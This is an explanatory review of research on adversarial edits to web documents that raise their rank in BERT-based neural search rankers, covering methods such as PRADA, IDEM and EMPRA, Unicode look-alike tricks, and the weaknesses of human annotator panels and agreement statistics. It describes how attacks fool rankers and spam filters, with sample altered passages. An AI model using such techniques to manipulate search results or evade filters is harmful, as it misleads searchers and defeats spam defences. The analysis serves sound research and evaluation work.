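# How researchers judge whether adversarially altered web documents still look natural

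## What is an altered web document, and who is supposed to miss the change?

An altered web document is a web page, or a passage from one, whose text someone has edited so that a search engine's ranking model places it higher for some query. The edit can be slight, such as swapping a few words for near-synonyms or adding a single sentence. Since the early 2020s, researchers in information retrieval, the branch of computer science that deals with search, have built programs that make such edits automatically, and they commonly claim that people will not notice. To support this claim, they have questioned human annotators, run grammar checkers and spam detectors, and computed how predictable the text is to a language model, but the results conflict.

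The research borrows its central idea from image recognition. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly so that a trained model gets it wrong. In the standard illustration, researchers add noise too faint to see to a photograph of a panda, and an image classifier labels the result a gibbon. A change to a picture is imperceptible if people can't see a difference when they compare the two versions side by side. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) point out in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* that this test is useless for text, because the difference is usually obvious to a reader who has both versions. "Imperceptible" must therefore mean something else when it describes a change to a text.

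### How a neural ranker orders pages

A search engine holds too many pages to run a large model over all of them for each query. *Robust Neural Information Retrieval*, a survey by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), describes the usual two-stage solution. First, a fast method picks a small set of candidates from millions of documents. Researchers often use BM25, a formula that gives a page a higher score for containing the query's words. Then a neural ranker, a language model trained to score how well a document answers a query, puts the candidates in order. *PRADA* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses 100 candidates per query, and *Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2023) uses 1,000.

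The ranker in most of these experiments is a cross-encoder. For each candidate document, the software joins the query and the document into one string, with a marker between them, and feeds it to a model such as BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. A final layer turns the model's internal representation of the pair into a relevance score, and sorting the candidates by score gives the results list. The score depends only on the words of the query and the document, so editing the document can change it. Commercial search engines also use links and many other signals.

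Both papers use MS MARCO, a public benchmark whose documents come from Bing's index of the web. It has two forms, full documents averaging 1,129 words and passages averaging 58, and the difference in length matters to anyone trying to hide an edit. Changing ten words alters less than one per cent of a typical document but about a sixth of a typical passage.

Searchers look mostly at the top few results, and traffic falls off steeply further down, so page owners gain by ranking higher. Some do this within the rules by improving the page, which is called white-hat search engine optimisation. Black-hat optimisation exploits loopholes in the ranking method. It produces web spam, pages that their owners have manipulated to rank "higher than they deserve", as Wu and colleagues put it. The word "deserve" excludes edits such as adding a good answer to the query, which also aim to raise the page's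 ranking but are not considered attacks.

### What the attacks leave in the text

Eight methods recur in this literature. Here is what a reader would find on the page after each.

- Term spamming, the oldest, repeats the query's words. In the version that Wu and colleagues tested, the query terms overwrite a run of up to fifty consecutive words in a long document.
- Query+ puts the query itself at the top of the page.
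- PRADA is a word-substitution attack: it replaces important words with near-synonyms, about 4% of the words in a long document and 8% in a short passage.
- Brittle-BERT puts a handful of words at the start of the page, chosen for their effect on rank alone, so they need not make sense together.
- PAT also puts a handful of words at the start, under some constraint on fluency and meaning, and the result can still look odd.
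- IDEM inserts one grammatical sentence of at most twelve words, which links the query to the page's subject and may sit anywhere between the existing sentences.
- EMPRA likewise adds a fluent sentence.
- RELEVANT either substitutes words or inserts them, and aims to lift the page for a whole group of related queries at once.

The methods near the bottom of the list were developed in response to complaints about those above them. Chen and colleagues, who introduced IDEM, criticize the earlier attacks for grammatical errors, impossible expressions and incoherent fragments that a simple filter would catch. Their criticism isn't neutral, because they were introducing a rival method. In their main example, inserting one sentence moves a document from rank 88 to rank 9.

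Crude spam also raises a document's ranking. Wu and colleagues counted how often an attacked document ranked higher than before. On long documents, repeating the query words succeeded 93.1% of the time and PRADA succeeded 96.7% of the time. On short passages, repetition succeeded more often than PRADA, by 99.5% to 91.4%. A page owner who cared only about the ranker would therefore have little reason to bother with PRADA's synonyms. PRADA's advantage over spam is that its changes are less noticeable, so the argument that such attacks are a new threat rests mostly on the claim that people and filters will miss them.

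### PRADA's definition, and a sample

Wu and colleagues define the task formally. Take a query q, an original document d, and a list L in which the ranker has ordered the candidates. The attacker looks for an altered document d_adv that satisfies

Rank_L(q, d_adv) < Rank_L(q, d), such that Sim(d, d_adv) ≥ ε.

Rank_L is the position in the list, so a smaller number is better. Sim measures how alike the two texts are in meaning. A separate model, usually the Universal Sentence Encoder, turns each text into a vector, and Sim is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. ε is the lowest similarity the attacker will accept.

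The formula does not mention people, so a program can satisfy it completely without establishing whether anybody would notice the change. The accompanying prose also requires the altered document to be "imperceptible to human judges yet misleading" to the ranker, grammatically fluent and consistent in meaning with the original. In the longer 2023 journal version, Wu and colleagues take imperceptibility to mean that the altered document should be semantically similar to the original and should easily escape spam detection. Human judges serve as a check on these two conditions.

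The general formula in the 2024 survey is looser still. There the attacker chooses the change p that maximises

K − π(q, d ⊕ p) + λ · Sim(d, d ⊕ p),

where π is the rank of the changed document, K is the length of the list that matters, and λ is a weight. Similarity has become one term in a sum. With a small λ, a large enough gain in rank can pay for almost any loss of resemblance. Liu and colleagues add that the altered document should "ideally" be imperceptible to human judges, and again this stays outside the mathematics.

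A sample shows what the definition lets through. Wu and colleagues print parts of one page about Japan's government, which stood at rank 60 for the query "government does do". These are the places where PRADA changed it:

| Original document | Altered document |
|---|---|
| what kind of government does japan have today? | what kind of government does japan have currently? |
| answered by the wiki answers community | answer by the wiki answers community |
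| japan is a constitutional monarchy | japan is a constitution monarchy |
| it awards the vote to all men and women | he awards the vote to all men and women |
| was this answer useful? | was this answer helpful? |
| what kind of government did japan have? | what kind of government did japan has? |
| the type of government like canada | the types of government like canadian |

The altered page rose to rank 35. For comparison, the researchers also spammed the original, producing several lines like "japan is a does do government does do government". That version reached rank 38.

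Of the eight swaps in the table, two use an ordinary synonym ("currently", "helpful"), five use another form of the same word, and one changes "it" to "he". A reader can judge as well as any annotator whether the right-hand column looks like the work of a careless writer, a poor translator or a program, though Wu and colleagues' annotators judged most of the PRADA documents to be unattacked. The left-hand column isn't well written either, and the query is hardly a question.

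With ten results to a page, rank 35 is on the fourth page, so most searchers would still never see this document. Wu and colleagues count it as a success because their success rate includes any improvement, however small.

### Four properties under one word

In the Japan sample, edits can damage grammar and meaning separately. "He awards the vote to all men and women" is grammatical but changes the meaning of the original sentence, while "constitution monarchy" is ungrammatical but clear. The word "imperceptible" covers both kinds of damage and at least two other things.

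Fluency concerns only the altered text. A reader can judge it without seeing the original, by asking whether the sentences are well formed and follow from one another. Chen and colleagues note in the IDEM paper that an inserted sentence will stand out if its content departs from the surrounding text, so IDEM scores each candidate sentence on both its fit with its neighbours and its effect on the document's rank.

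Meaning is a relation between two texts, and nobody can check whether it has survived without both of them.

True relevance is how well a page answers the query, as judged by a fair assessor. An attack on a ranking system must leave the page as irrelevant as it was, just as an attack on a film review classifier must leave a negative review negative. If the edit made the review positive, the classifier would be right to label it positive. Keeping a page's original meaning does not guarantee that its relevance stays the same. An insertion attack leaves every old sentence in place, but the new sentence may answer a query that the page did not address before, in which case the page deserves part of its higher rank.

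Suspicion is a state of mind in the reader. Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, proposed a test for its absence, which they call non-suspicion. Judges look at a shuffled mix of real and altered texts and guess which is which. An altered text passes if no more than a preset share of judges call it computer-altered. Tonni and colleagues object that a yes-or-no question hides differences between texts. They give the example of a film review that begins "graced with the kind of social texture and realism". One attack turns "graced" into "gaced". Another produces "complied with the kind of social textures and lifelike". Both versions are faulty English, but a reader will take the first for a typing error, while the second looks like the work of a machine. A text without errors can also arouse suspicion, as a flawless paragraph about cheap loans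 would in the middle of the page on Japan.

Terms vary from paper to paper, which makes results hard to compare. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) uses "naturalness" for a group of four criteria, one of which is suspicion. When one paper reports that its altered texts are natural and another reports that similar texts are suspicious, their judges may have answered different questions.

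### Four observers

Whether a change goes unnoticed also depends on who is looking, and with what.

The visitor arrives from a results list looking for an answer and has not been prompted to think about tampering. They may skip the altered sentence, or notice "did japan has" and conclude that the site is badly written. The similarity condition in PRADA's formula is irrelevant to this visitor, who has never seen the earlier version and so cannot compare the two.

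Unlike visitors, annotators have been told that some of the documents are attacked. In the PRADA study, they marked each of 1,080 documents as attacked or not. A third were originals, a third were altered by PRADA and a third were query-word spam. Annotators who know that attacks are present will look harder than a visitor does. They may also see attacks where there are none, since ordinary web pages contain plenty of bad grammar.

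A filter is a program that computes a number for each page and flags the page if the number crosses a threshold. The number may be a count of grammatical errors or a measure of how heavily the page relies on likely query words. A filter applies the same rule to every page, but it can't detect anything the rule doesn't cover. Liu and colleagues say that one widely used spam detector can only catch changes that add query terms, and that it still often misclassifies pages.

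A search engine that has visited the page before may also detect the change. Search engines revisit pages to keep their index fresh, and an engine that stores earlier copies can compare last month's text with today's side by side. Eight odd replacements on an otherwise unchanged page would show up as eight differences. The engine might not penalize the page for them, since owners correct and reword their pages all the time. If an attacker publishes a new page with the alteration already in it, the engine has no earlier copy to compare.

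### Characters that no reader can see

Some edits change the text a computer processes without visibly changing what a person reads. Computers store each character as a number, its code point in the Unicode standard, and a font turns that number into a shape on the screen. Different code points can produce the same shape, as with the Latin letter H and the Cyrillic letter Н. Others, such as the zero-width space, produce no visible shape.

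Boucher, Pajola and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Big Brother*, used such characters against Google, Bing and Elasticsearch, an open-source search engine. Their illustration is the word "dog" with look-alikes in place of its first two letters. A person sees "dog". An engine that compares code points treats it as a different word, and a search for it brings up only pages that contain the same disguised spelling. For the experiment they put copies of 100 articles from Simple Wikipedia online, each in eight versions: one untouched, the others with a different kind of hidden change. They then searched with the ordinary and the altered article titles, and the attack succeeded on all three engines. (Elasticsearch, which they could run themselves, got the whole of Simple Wikipedia.)

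PRADA raises a page's rank for the ordinary query, whereas this attack tends to remove the disguised page from those results and make it surface only when somebody searches with the disguised spelling. Boucher and colleagues imagine a fraudster who advertises an unproven drug on social media under a disguised spelling of its name. A victim who copies the name into a search box finds only the fraudster's own sites.

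Replacing letters with look-alike characters is as close to imperceptible as a change to text can be. A reader can put the two versions side by side, as with the panda, and find no difference on screen, so fluency, meaning and relevance are all intact. But a program that lists the code points will find a Cyrillic letter inside an English word in a single pass. *Weaponizing Unicodes with Deep Learning*, a 2020 paper on finding look-alike characters, describes how security staff can use a table of them to look up the possible look-alikes for any letter, or to convert a disguised string back into one standard spelling. According to *Occluded Oculus* (2026), most readers miss look-alikes, but some fonts draw them differently and some software displays their Unicode values.

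A scan of this kind can find invisible characters but can't show why they are there, since they also have legitimate uses in formatting. The scan also helps only if someone runs it. In 2023, Boucher and colleagues' pages went through two of the world's largest search engines with changes that a few lines of code would have exposed.

Unlike Unicode tricks, synonym attacks make changes that readers can see, but they use ordinary letters, so a scan of the characters finds nothing unusual. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) calls the aim of the Unicode tricks visual imperceptibility and the aim of the synonym attacks semantic imperceptibility. Wu and colleagues chose to change words rather than characters partly because they thought character edits tend to make a text less natural and are easy for a spelling or grammar checker to find.

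### Does an attacker need to go unnoticed?

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue that researchers require changes to be imperceptible but real attackers do not. Their main example is a person who wants to post abuse on a site that filters it. The post has to get past the filter and still get the insult across. If a stray space in the middle of a swear word does both, it doesn't matter that every reader can see it. They show that a synonym attack on the same sentence can turn the abuse into nonsense, which defeats its purpose. They therefore rank the attacker's goals, putting fooling the detector, preserving the message and making few attempts ahead of small edits and good prose.

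They also built a crude attack to match, called ROCKET, which inserts spaces and symbols, drops or swaps letters, and adds harmless words. On a collection of offensive tweets, it beat the filter 72.4% of the time, with about 18 tries per text. The best word-substitution attack they tested succeeded 66.9% of the time and needed about 233 tries. These results support their point about effort but do less to support any argument about spam, because on a set of junk e-mails ROCKET succeeded 1.1% of the time and no method did better than 2.2%. They also concede that spam and fake news get more of the response their senders want when the text is fluent and looks natural. They ask researchers to stop putting polish first when the attacker has to give up something else to get it.

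Tonni and colleagues set out the opposing argument that some attackers must convince people as well as a machine. A fake review must get past a classifier and then persuade a shopper. A phishing email must get through the spam filter and then fool a reader whom standard security training has taught to look for clumsy English. Dyrmishi and colleagues go further and argue that an attack has a negligible effect on readers who suspect a machine is behind the text, even if it fooled the model. The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, because each has a particular victim in mind. Imperceptibility matters only to the extent that the attack must deceive that victim.

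Anyone who alters a web page to raise its ranking must fool the ranker and get past any spam rules the search engine enforces, because a demotion cancels the gain. Whether the change must also fool visitors depends on where it appears and how the page makes money. Visitors never see some of the places where spammers have traditionally put their words, such as the meta tags in a page's header. A seller of counterfeit medicine needs visitors' trust and has good reason to avoid ungrammatical phrases such as "constitution monarchy". The owner of a page that earns money from advertisements needs much less trust, because the advertisements have loaded by the time a visitor notices the bad grammar.

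## What do human annotators say about altered documents?

Papers on ranking attacks usually include a small test in which a few annotators read a shuffled mix of original and altered documents and mark the ones they think were attacked. In most of these tests, annotators marked altered documents noticeably more often than originals. They also marked many originals, which makes the scores easy to misread.

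### The test that PRADA's authors devised

To test PRADA, Wu and colleagues took nine long documents for each of 40 queries. Three labellers judged these 360 originals, shuffled with the PRADA version and the query-stuffed version of each. They marked each text 0 for "attacked" or 1 for "not attacked", rated its grammar from 1 to 5, and rated how much of the original meaning each altered version kept. The imperceptibility score is the average of the zeros and ones, so 0.85 means that 85% of the judgements were "not attacked".

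The originals scored 0.88, PRADA's documents 0.85 and the stuffed documents 0.06. Their grammar ratings were 3.50, 3.23 and 1.69, respectively. Wu and colleagues conclude that PRADA fools the ranker with "small indiscernible perturbations of text".

The stuffed documents act as a control, showing that the labellers were reading and were willing to give a 0. But a run of up to fifty query words in the middle of a page is very easy to spot, and a labeller who catches it may still miss "constitution monarchy" further down. The workload makes such misses likely. All three labellers apparently judged every text, since Wu and colleagues report how far the three agreed. At the collection's average length of 1,129 words, each had about 1.2 million words to read, which would take two working weeks at 250 words a minute. Labellers who skimmed would have produced the same pattern, with the stuffed pages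 near zero and everything else near the top.

### Four later panels

Later researchers also asked annotators whether documents had been attacked, but changed much of the rest of the test. In *Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested their attack, RELEVANT, by asking three annotators to judge 50 altered documents per attack, along with the originals. They cite the 2022 paper that introduced PAT as the model for this sampling. Their documents came from the same collection as Wu and colleagues' but were shorter, averaging 408 words.

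For IDEM, Chen and colleagues mixed 32 original short passages with 32 from each of six attack settings. They split them into two groups and gave each group to two computer science graduate students who knew how ranking attacks work. The students labeled each passage as attacked or normal but did not rate its fluency.

In *EMPRA*, Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2024) showed two annotators a query and a passage and asked whether the passage appeared to be manipulated and how fluent it was. Their 2026 revision reports new scores from a second panel for 32 original passages and for the same passages after each of eight attacks. The perplexity and grammar figures for the attacks common to both versions are identical, so the second panel probably judged the same texts as the first.

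The annotators in the 2026 study were a graduate student and an undergraduate, both from outside computer science because the researchers wanted people closer to typical readers. They had a training session, a written guideline and a practice quiz. The researchers invented the practice examples so that the annotators wouldn't learn the patterns of a particular attack, and didn't tell them which texts were originals.

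The question had also become broader. Annotators gave a passage a 1 if it read as coherent and looked "natural and trustworthy for the query", and a 0 if it had flaws such as awkward insertions, redundant content or unnatural phrasing. They could therefore give a clumsy original a 0 without suspecting tampering.

### PRADA's score in each panel

PRADA is the only one of the newer attacks that all five panels judged, so it gives the best comparison between the panels. The last column of the table below, calculated from the two scores, shows the share of documents the annotators would label correctly if half were originals and half were PRADA documents, and they marked each kind at the same rate as before. Guessing would give 50%.

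| Panel | Average text | Words PRADA changed | Originals | PRADA | Correct calls on an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, 2022 | 1,129 words | 4% | 0.88 | 0.85 | 51.5% |
| Liu and colleagues, 2023 | 408 words | up to 12% | 0.89 | 0.62 | 63.5% |
| Chen and colleagues, 2023 | 58 words | about 7–12% | 0.69 | 0.45 | 62% |
| Bigdeli and colleagues, 2024 version | 58 words | about 7–12% | 0.50 | 0.42 | 54% |
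| Bigdeli and colleagues, 2026 version | 58 words | about 7–12% | 0.75 | 0.52 | 61.5% |

(The text lengths are averages for the collection or the target documents, not for the sample the annotators read. The 7–12% comes from the 2026 paper's measurements of how much original wording PRADA left in place across its 10,000 main target passages. All three passage panels capped PRADA at 20 changed words.)

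PRADA's scores differ from the originals' by similar amounts in the three panels from 2023 and 2026 (0.27, 0.24 and 0.23), although its raw scores range from 0.45 to 0.62. The panels had different readers and texts of different lengths, but in each one PRADA's edits added about 25 "attacked" marks per hundred judgements, whereas Wu and colleagues found an increase of three. Even with the larger increase, annotators who had been told to look for attacks would have sorted originals from PRADA documents correctly less than two-thirds of the time.

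The amount of editing explains part of the difference. PRADA changes about twice the share of words in a short passage as in a long document, and Wu and colleagues showed their labellers only the long documents. In the RELEVANT experiment, PRADA could replace 50 words in documents that averaged 408, or about one word in eight. Liu and colleagues also used PRADA for a task it wasn't designed for, which was to raise a page's ranking for some twenty related queries with one edit.

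The density of changed words can't be the whole explanation, though. At 4%, a long document of average length contains about 45 changed words, while a passage at 7.8% contains four or five. A single error like "did japan has" is enough to make a careful reader suspicious, and the long document offers about ten times as many chances to find one. The long documents still passed more often, which suggests that Wu and colleagues' labellers went by their general impression of a page.

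An attack's score also tends to vary with whether the paper proposes it or uses it as a baseline. PRADA scored 0.85 in the 2022 paper that proposed it, but 0.62 when the RELEVANT paper compared it with its successor. Five of PRADA's six authors also wrote the RELEVANT paper, so rivalry between laboratories doesn't explain the drop. IDEM's scores fell too. Its two settings scored 0.78 and 0.64 in Chen and colleagues' own panel, against 0.69 for the originals, but it scored 0.55 against 0.75 in the 2026 EMPRA panel. Each new attack scored higher than any other attack in its own paper, except EMPRA, which came behind GPT-4's rewrites in both versions and behind IDEM in the first.

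### Crude insertions and fluent ones

In the EMPRA preprint, Bigdeli and colleagues show how each attack altered the same passage. The 43-word original advises readers to tell their health care provider which supplements they take, and says that women need more folic acid, calcium and iron in pregnancy. It ranked 91st for the query "Can anyone take prenatal vitamins?" The scores below are for all the texts each attack produced for the panels, with the 2024 score first and the 2026 score second. The originals scored 0.50 in 2024 and 0.75 in 2026.

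- Brittle-BERT opened the passage with "aanatnat anyone canva taking 167 x" and a few more fragments, which took it to rank 1. Scores: 0.47, then 0.16.
- PAT opened it with "no, if anyone could even take preca". Rank 1. Scores: 0.55, then 0.41.
- Query+ opened it with the query. Rank 1. Scores: 0.50, then 0.47.
- PRADA changed six words, producing "health care purveyor", "you are took" and "vitamins and metallurgical". Rank 49. Scores: 0.42, then 0.52.
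- IDEM added "Children, not pregnant mothers, cannot take prenatal vitamins." Rank 2. Scores: 0.63, then 0.55.
- EMPRA added a sentence that begins "During pregnancy, anyone can take a prenatal vitamin". Rank 1. Scores: 0.59, then 0.58.
- GPT-4, which the researchers had told to attack the document while keeping its content and structure, rewrote the whole passage in stiff, wordy English. Rank 33. Scores: 0.64, then 0.66.

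The trained annotators in the 2026 study rejected Brittle-BERT's fragments five times out of six. They were much more tolerant of Query+, perhaps because a complete question at the top of a passage looks like a heading on an FAQ page. When Liu and colleagues instead put a few random words from the queries at the top of a page, the score was 0.05. Chen and colleagues' students were less tolerant of the complete question, giving Query+ 0.36, the lowest score of any attack in their panel, and Brittle-BERT 0.50.

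PAT's score depends on how much text it adds and the length of the text it adds to. When Liu and colleagues let it add at most five words to the front of a document of several hundred words, it scored 0.73, against 0.89 for the originals. With up to twelve words in front of a short passage, it scored 0.55 against 0.69 in Chen and colleagues' panel, and 0.41 against 0.75 in the 2026 EMPRA panel. *Led to Mislead*, by Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues, cites the IDEM and EMPRA papers when it warns that such phrases can look out of place to attentive readers. The paper presents a newer attack that trains a language model to write the inserted text.

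An attacker can get a better imperceptibility score by giving up a few places in rank. RELEVANT normally rewards its program for fluent insertions and for synonyms that preserve meaning. When Liu and colleagues removed those rewards, the imperceptibility score dropped from 0.82 to 0.14 for inserted phrases and from 0.75 to 0.34 for word substitutions. Inserted phrases raised a page by 36.7 places on average with the rewards and 39.2 without them, while substitutions raised it by 27.8 with them and 33.7 without. Annotators clearly respond to the quality of the text, at least when the difference is this large.

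### Originals that look attacked

Annotators labelled untouched documents as attacked in 12% of judgements in the PRADA panel, 11% in the RELEVANT panel, 31% in the IDEM panel, 50% in the 2024 EMPRA panel and 25% in the 2026 EMPRA panel. An imperceptibility score therefore can't be interpreted without the score for the original documents. For example, IDEM scored 0.55 in the 2026 EMPRA panel, but the same annotators also labelled 25% of the unedited documents as attacked, so the score doesn't mean that they detected 45% of IDEM's edits.

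Such mistakes are easy to make with ordinary web text. One of the RELEVANT paper's examples is a resort hotel's page that begins with leftover text from the site's menu, "Skip to main content Account Sign in to see exclusive Member Discount". PAT added "inclusiveb resortrao taxi all" before this text, and RELEVANT added "all inclusive resort was". A reader may take either phrase for part of the menu, and a reader who doesn't know how scraped pages look may find the unaltered version suspicious.

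Annotators judged originals less favorably in the three panels that used short passages than in the two that used full documents. A passage extracted from a web page can start or stop in the middle of an explanation, and annotators may take this abruptness for a sign of tampering. The share of originals may also matter, because annotators who keep finding altered texts will come to expect them. Originals were a third of the texts in the PRADA test, a seventh in the IDEM test and a ninth in the 2026 EMPRA test.

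Repetition could have the opposite effect. Both annotators in the 2026 study judged all nine versions of every passage, in random order. Five of the eight attacks keep the original sentences and add new text, so by the fourth or fifth version an annotator could have recognized the familiar part and noticed the addition. Visitors to a web page don't see the other versions. Seeing them makes the test more like a side-by-side comparison, which the idea of imperceptible text edits was not supposed to require.

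The two EMPRA panels show how much the annotators and their instructions can change the result. Between 2024 and 2026, the originals' score rose by 0.25, as much as the whole gap between originals and PRADA in the later panels, while Brittle-BERT's fell by 0.31. The first two annotators accepted passages with openings like "aanatnat anyone canva" almost as often as untouched ones, so they can hardly have been telling attacked texts from normal ones. Training probably helped the second pair, but they were also different people working with a fuller definition, and the two papers give no way to separate these causes.

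### Altered texts that outscored the originals

Annotators have sometimes rated altered texts as more natural than the originals. In Chen and colleagues' panel, IDEM's texts scored 0.78 and the originals 0.69. In the 2024 EMPRA panel, four attacks scored above the originals' 0.50, with GPT-4's rewrites highest at 0.64. Bigdeli and colleagues took this as evidence that the attacks "maintain reader confidence". In the 2026 panel, every attack scored below the originals. GPT-4's rewrites again scored highest among the attacks, but were 0.09 below the originals.

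The remaining score, IDEM's 0.78, is weak evidence. IDEM got it when choosing from 100 candidate sentences. When it could choose from 500, it moved more passages into the top ten, but its score dropped to 0.64, below the originals. The two settings produced text of almost equal perplexity and equal Grammarly quality, so it is hard to say what difference the students could have seen. They barely agreed with each other about the texts that scored 0.78, and the lead over the originals was about six judgements out of 64.

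If the lead was real, though, the students must have been responding to something other than tampering, because adding a sentence can't make a page less tampered with. A passage that starts abruptly may read better when one of IDEM's well-fitted sentences introduces it. When annotators see the query, as they did in both EMPRA panels, an added sentence on the query's subject could also make an irrelevant passage seem less out of place. In either case the annotators would be rating the writing, and an attack could score higher than the original by improving poor prose.

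Claims that an altered text is "as natural as the original" are also hard to interpret, because the two scores can be equal when the edit is good, when the annotators think badly of ordinary web text, or when they are guessing. The 2024 EMPRA panel gave originals and Query+ the same score, 0.50, which random guessing would also produce on average. The PRADA panel is better evidence of equality because its labellers accepted most originals and rejected the stuffed pages, though it tested PRADA only where its edits were sparsest.

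Fluency ratings also don't reliably track whether annotators accept a document as unattacked. Liu and colleagues' annotators rated original documents 4.68 out of 5 for fluency, while Wu and colleagues' annotators rated originals from the same collection 3.50, yet the two panels accepted almost the same share of them as unattacked. In 2026, a single panel rated GPT-4's rewrites as more fluent than the originals, at 3.66 against 3.52, but accepted them less often. Something other than fluency evidently bothered the two annotators, who had been told to look for redundant content as well as bad phrasing.

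EMPRA's texts scored 0.09 above the originals in the paper's 2024 version and 0.17 below them in the 2026 version. Both abstracts nevertheless describe them as texts that "remain imperceptible to humans". On the 2026 scores, the two annotators would have judged correctly 58.5% of the time on an even mix of originals and EMPRA's texts, and 54.5% of the time with GPT-4's. GPT-4's rewrites came closest to passing as originals, but they were less useful to an attacker because they moved 65% of passages from ranks 51–100 into the top ten, while EMPRA moved 95.6%.

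## How far can small annotator panels be trusted?

The panels that judged ranking attacks had two to four members, and only Wu and colleagues' labellers saw more than 50 texts per attack. An average from so few people and texts is unreliable if the annotators were guessing, or if another 32 texts would have produced a different average. Kappa, a measure of agreement, helps assess whether they were guessing, and a short calculation gives the sampling error.

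### Agreement beyond chance

Two annotators who call nearly everything normal will agree most of the time, whether or not they have read the texts. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the share of texts that both annotators labeled the same way. Chance agreement is the share they would be expected to label the same way if each assigned labels at random while keeping their own overall rate of "normal" labels. Cohen's kappa is 1 when the annotators agree fully and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

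If one annotator calls 27 of 32 passages normal, the other calls 23 normal, and they agree on 20 normal passages and two attacked ones, their observed agreement is 22/32, or 0.69. By chance they would both say "normal" 27/32 × 23/32 = 0.61 of the time and both say "attacked" 5/32 × 9/32 = 0.04 of the time, so chance agreement is 0.65. Kappa is therefore (0.69 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or 0.11. These labels would reproduce both the score of 0.78 and the kappa of 0.11 that Chen and colleagues report for IDEM's better-scoring setting.

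The table gives the kappas for the question of whether a text had been attacked. Wu and colleagues had three labellers, so they used Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two people.

| Texts | Wu and colleagues, 2022 | Chen and colleagues, 2023 | Bigdeli and colleagues, 2024 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 0.475 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| PRADA | 0.486 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Repeated query words | 0.647 | – | – |
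| Query+ | – | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Brittle-BERT | – | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| PAT | – | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| IDEM, 100 candidate sentences | – | 0.11 | – |
| IDEM, 500 candidate sentences | – | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| EMPRA | – | – | 0.48 |
| GPT-4 | – | – | 0.26 |

Wu and colleagues' labellers called 12% of originals attacked. Their kappa of 0.475 means that when one labeller called an original attacked, another had about a 54% chance of agreeing, compared with 12% by chance alone. They were therefore reacting to something on the page. Nobody had tampered with the originals, so the labellers shared an idea of what a bad page looks like. Agreement doesn't show that labellers are accurate, because three who all overlook "constitution monarchy" agree completely.

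### Low agreement as a sign of success

Wu and colleagues describe their kappas above 0.4 as "moderate agreement" about the quality of PRADA's texts. Chen and colleagues call IDEM's much lower kappa of 0.11 reasonable, arguing that annotators will find it hard to agree about a well-hidden attack.

The panel's results on the original passages are a problem for this reading. The students agreed at 0.44 on those passages, even though there was no tampering to find. Some web passages look wrong anyway, and two readers will tend to pick the same ones. IDEM adds a sentence and leaves the rest alone, so those passages would still look wrong after the change. If the students couldn't notice the added sentence, they should have agreed about as well as they did on the originals.

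The drop may be mostly noise. If Chen and colleagues computed kappa over all 32 passages, their published figures imply that the students gave matching labels to 22 of IDEM's passages and 24 of the originals. The rest of the drop in kappa comes from chance agreement, which rose from about 0.55 to 0.65 because the students called more of IDEM's passages normal. A kappa from 32 passages is also very imprecise. The 95% interval around IDEM's 0.11, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from roughly −0.35 to 0.57 and includes every other kappa in that panel except PAT's.

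A kappa near zero can mean that annotators were guessing or that they applied different standards. If one annotator always accepts gibberish as web debris and another always rejects it, their average score is 0.50 and their kappa is 0. Something like this probably happened in the 2024 EMPRA panel, whose annotators gave Brittle-BERT's gibberish 0.47 with a kappa of 0.01. The gibberish can't have been too subtle for them to notice. They also weren't guessing throughout. On Query+ they agreed on 24 of 32 passages, and two people tossing coins would agree on at least that many about once in 300 attempts. On the originals they agreed on 20, which coin-tossers would match or beat about one time in nine.

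Their fluency ratings agreed even less, with a kappa of 0.02 for the originals and 0.01 for EMPRA's and IDEM's texts. Plain kappa counts a 3 against a 4 as just as large a disagreement as a 1 against a 5, which may have made these values look worse than they are. Even so, the average ratings for the eight kinds of text ran only from 3.33 to 3.72, and ratings that match no better than chance can't support a ranking within so narrow a range.

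The PRADA panel also agreed poorly on pages that all the labellers knew were bad, because they differed over how bad the pages were. Its lowest kappa for grammar, 0.177, was for the pages stuffed with query words, which the labellers rated 1.69 out of 5.

### What 64 judgements can show

In Chen and colleagues' panel, IDEM's lead over the originals, 0.78 against 0.69, rests on 64 judgements of each kind of text. Treating the judgements as independent, the margin of error on that lead is

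1.96 × √(0.78 × 0.22 / 64 + 0.69 × 0.31 / 64) ≈ 0.15,

so the 95% interval runs from about −0.06 to +0.24. IDEM's passages might look much more normal than originals or slightly less so.

The judgements aren't independent, however, because two students read each passage, and a clumsy passage can get an "attacked" label from both for the same reason. The usual correction multiplies each variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of labels per passage and ρ is the correlation between them. Using kappa to estimate ρ widens the interval to about −0.08 to +0.26. This interval still doesn't account for differences between readers, which four students are too few to measure.

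The same panel does show that readers notice PRADA. Its documents scored 0.24 below the originals, and after the same correction the gap is between 0.03 and 0.44. A small panel can thus detect a clumsy attack, but it has trouble confirming that a better one leaves the text looking natural.

How many judgements would be enough? Suppose annotators accept 70% of originals and 60% of altered texts. To have an 80% chance of detecting this gap, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a researcher needs

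(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.40) / 0.10² ≈ 350

judgements of each kind of text. If two people label every passage and agree as well as Chen and colleagues' students did on originals, the number rises to about 500, or 250 passages read twice. That would not be ruinous. Seven kinds of text at 500 short passages each come to about 200,000 words, some fourteen hours of reading to share out among the annotators.

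With 64 judgements of each kind, a panel would miss a true ten-point gap nearly four times in five. A finding of "no significant difference" therefore doesn't show that two scores are equal. A significance test checks whether the data are strong enough to reject the assumption that there is no gap. The fewer judgements researchers collect, the more likely they are to miss a real gap and report that nobody could tell the texts apart.

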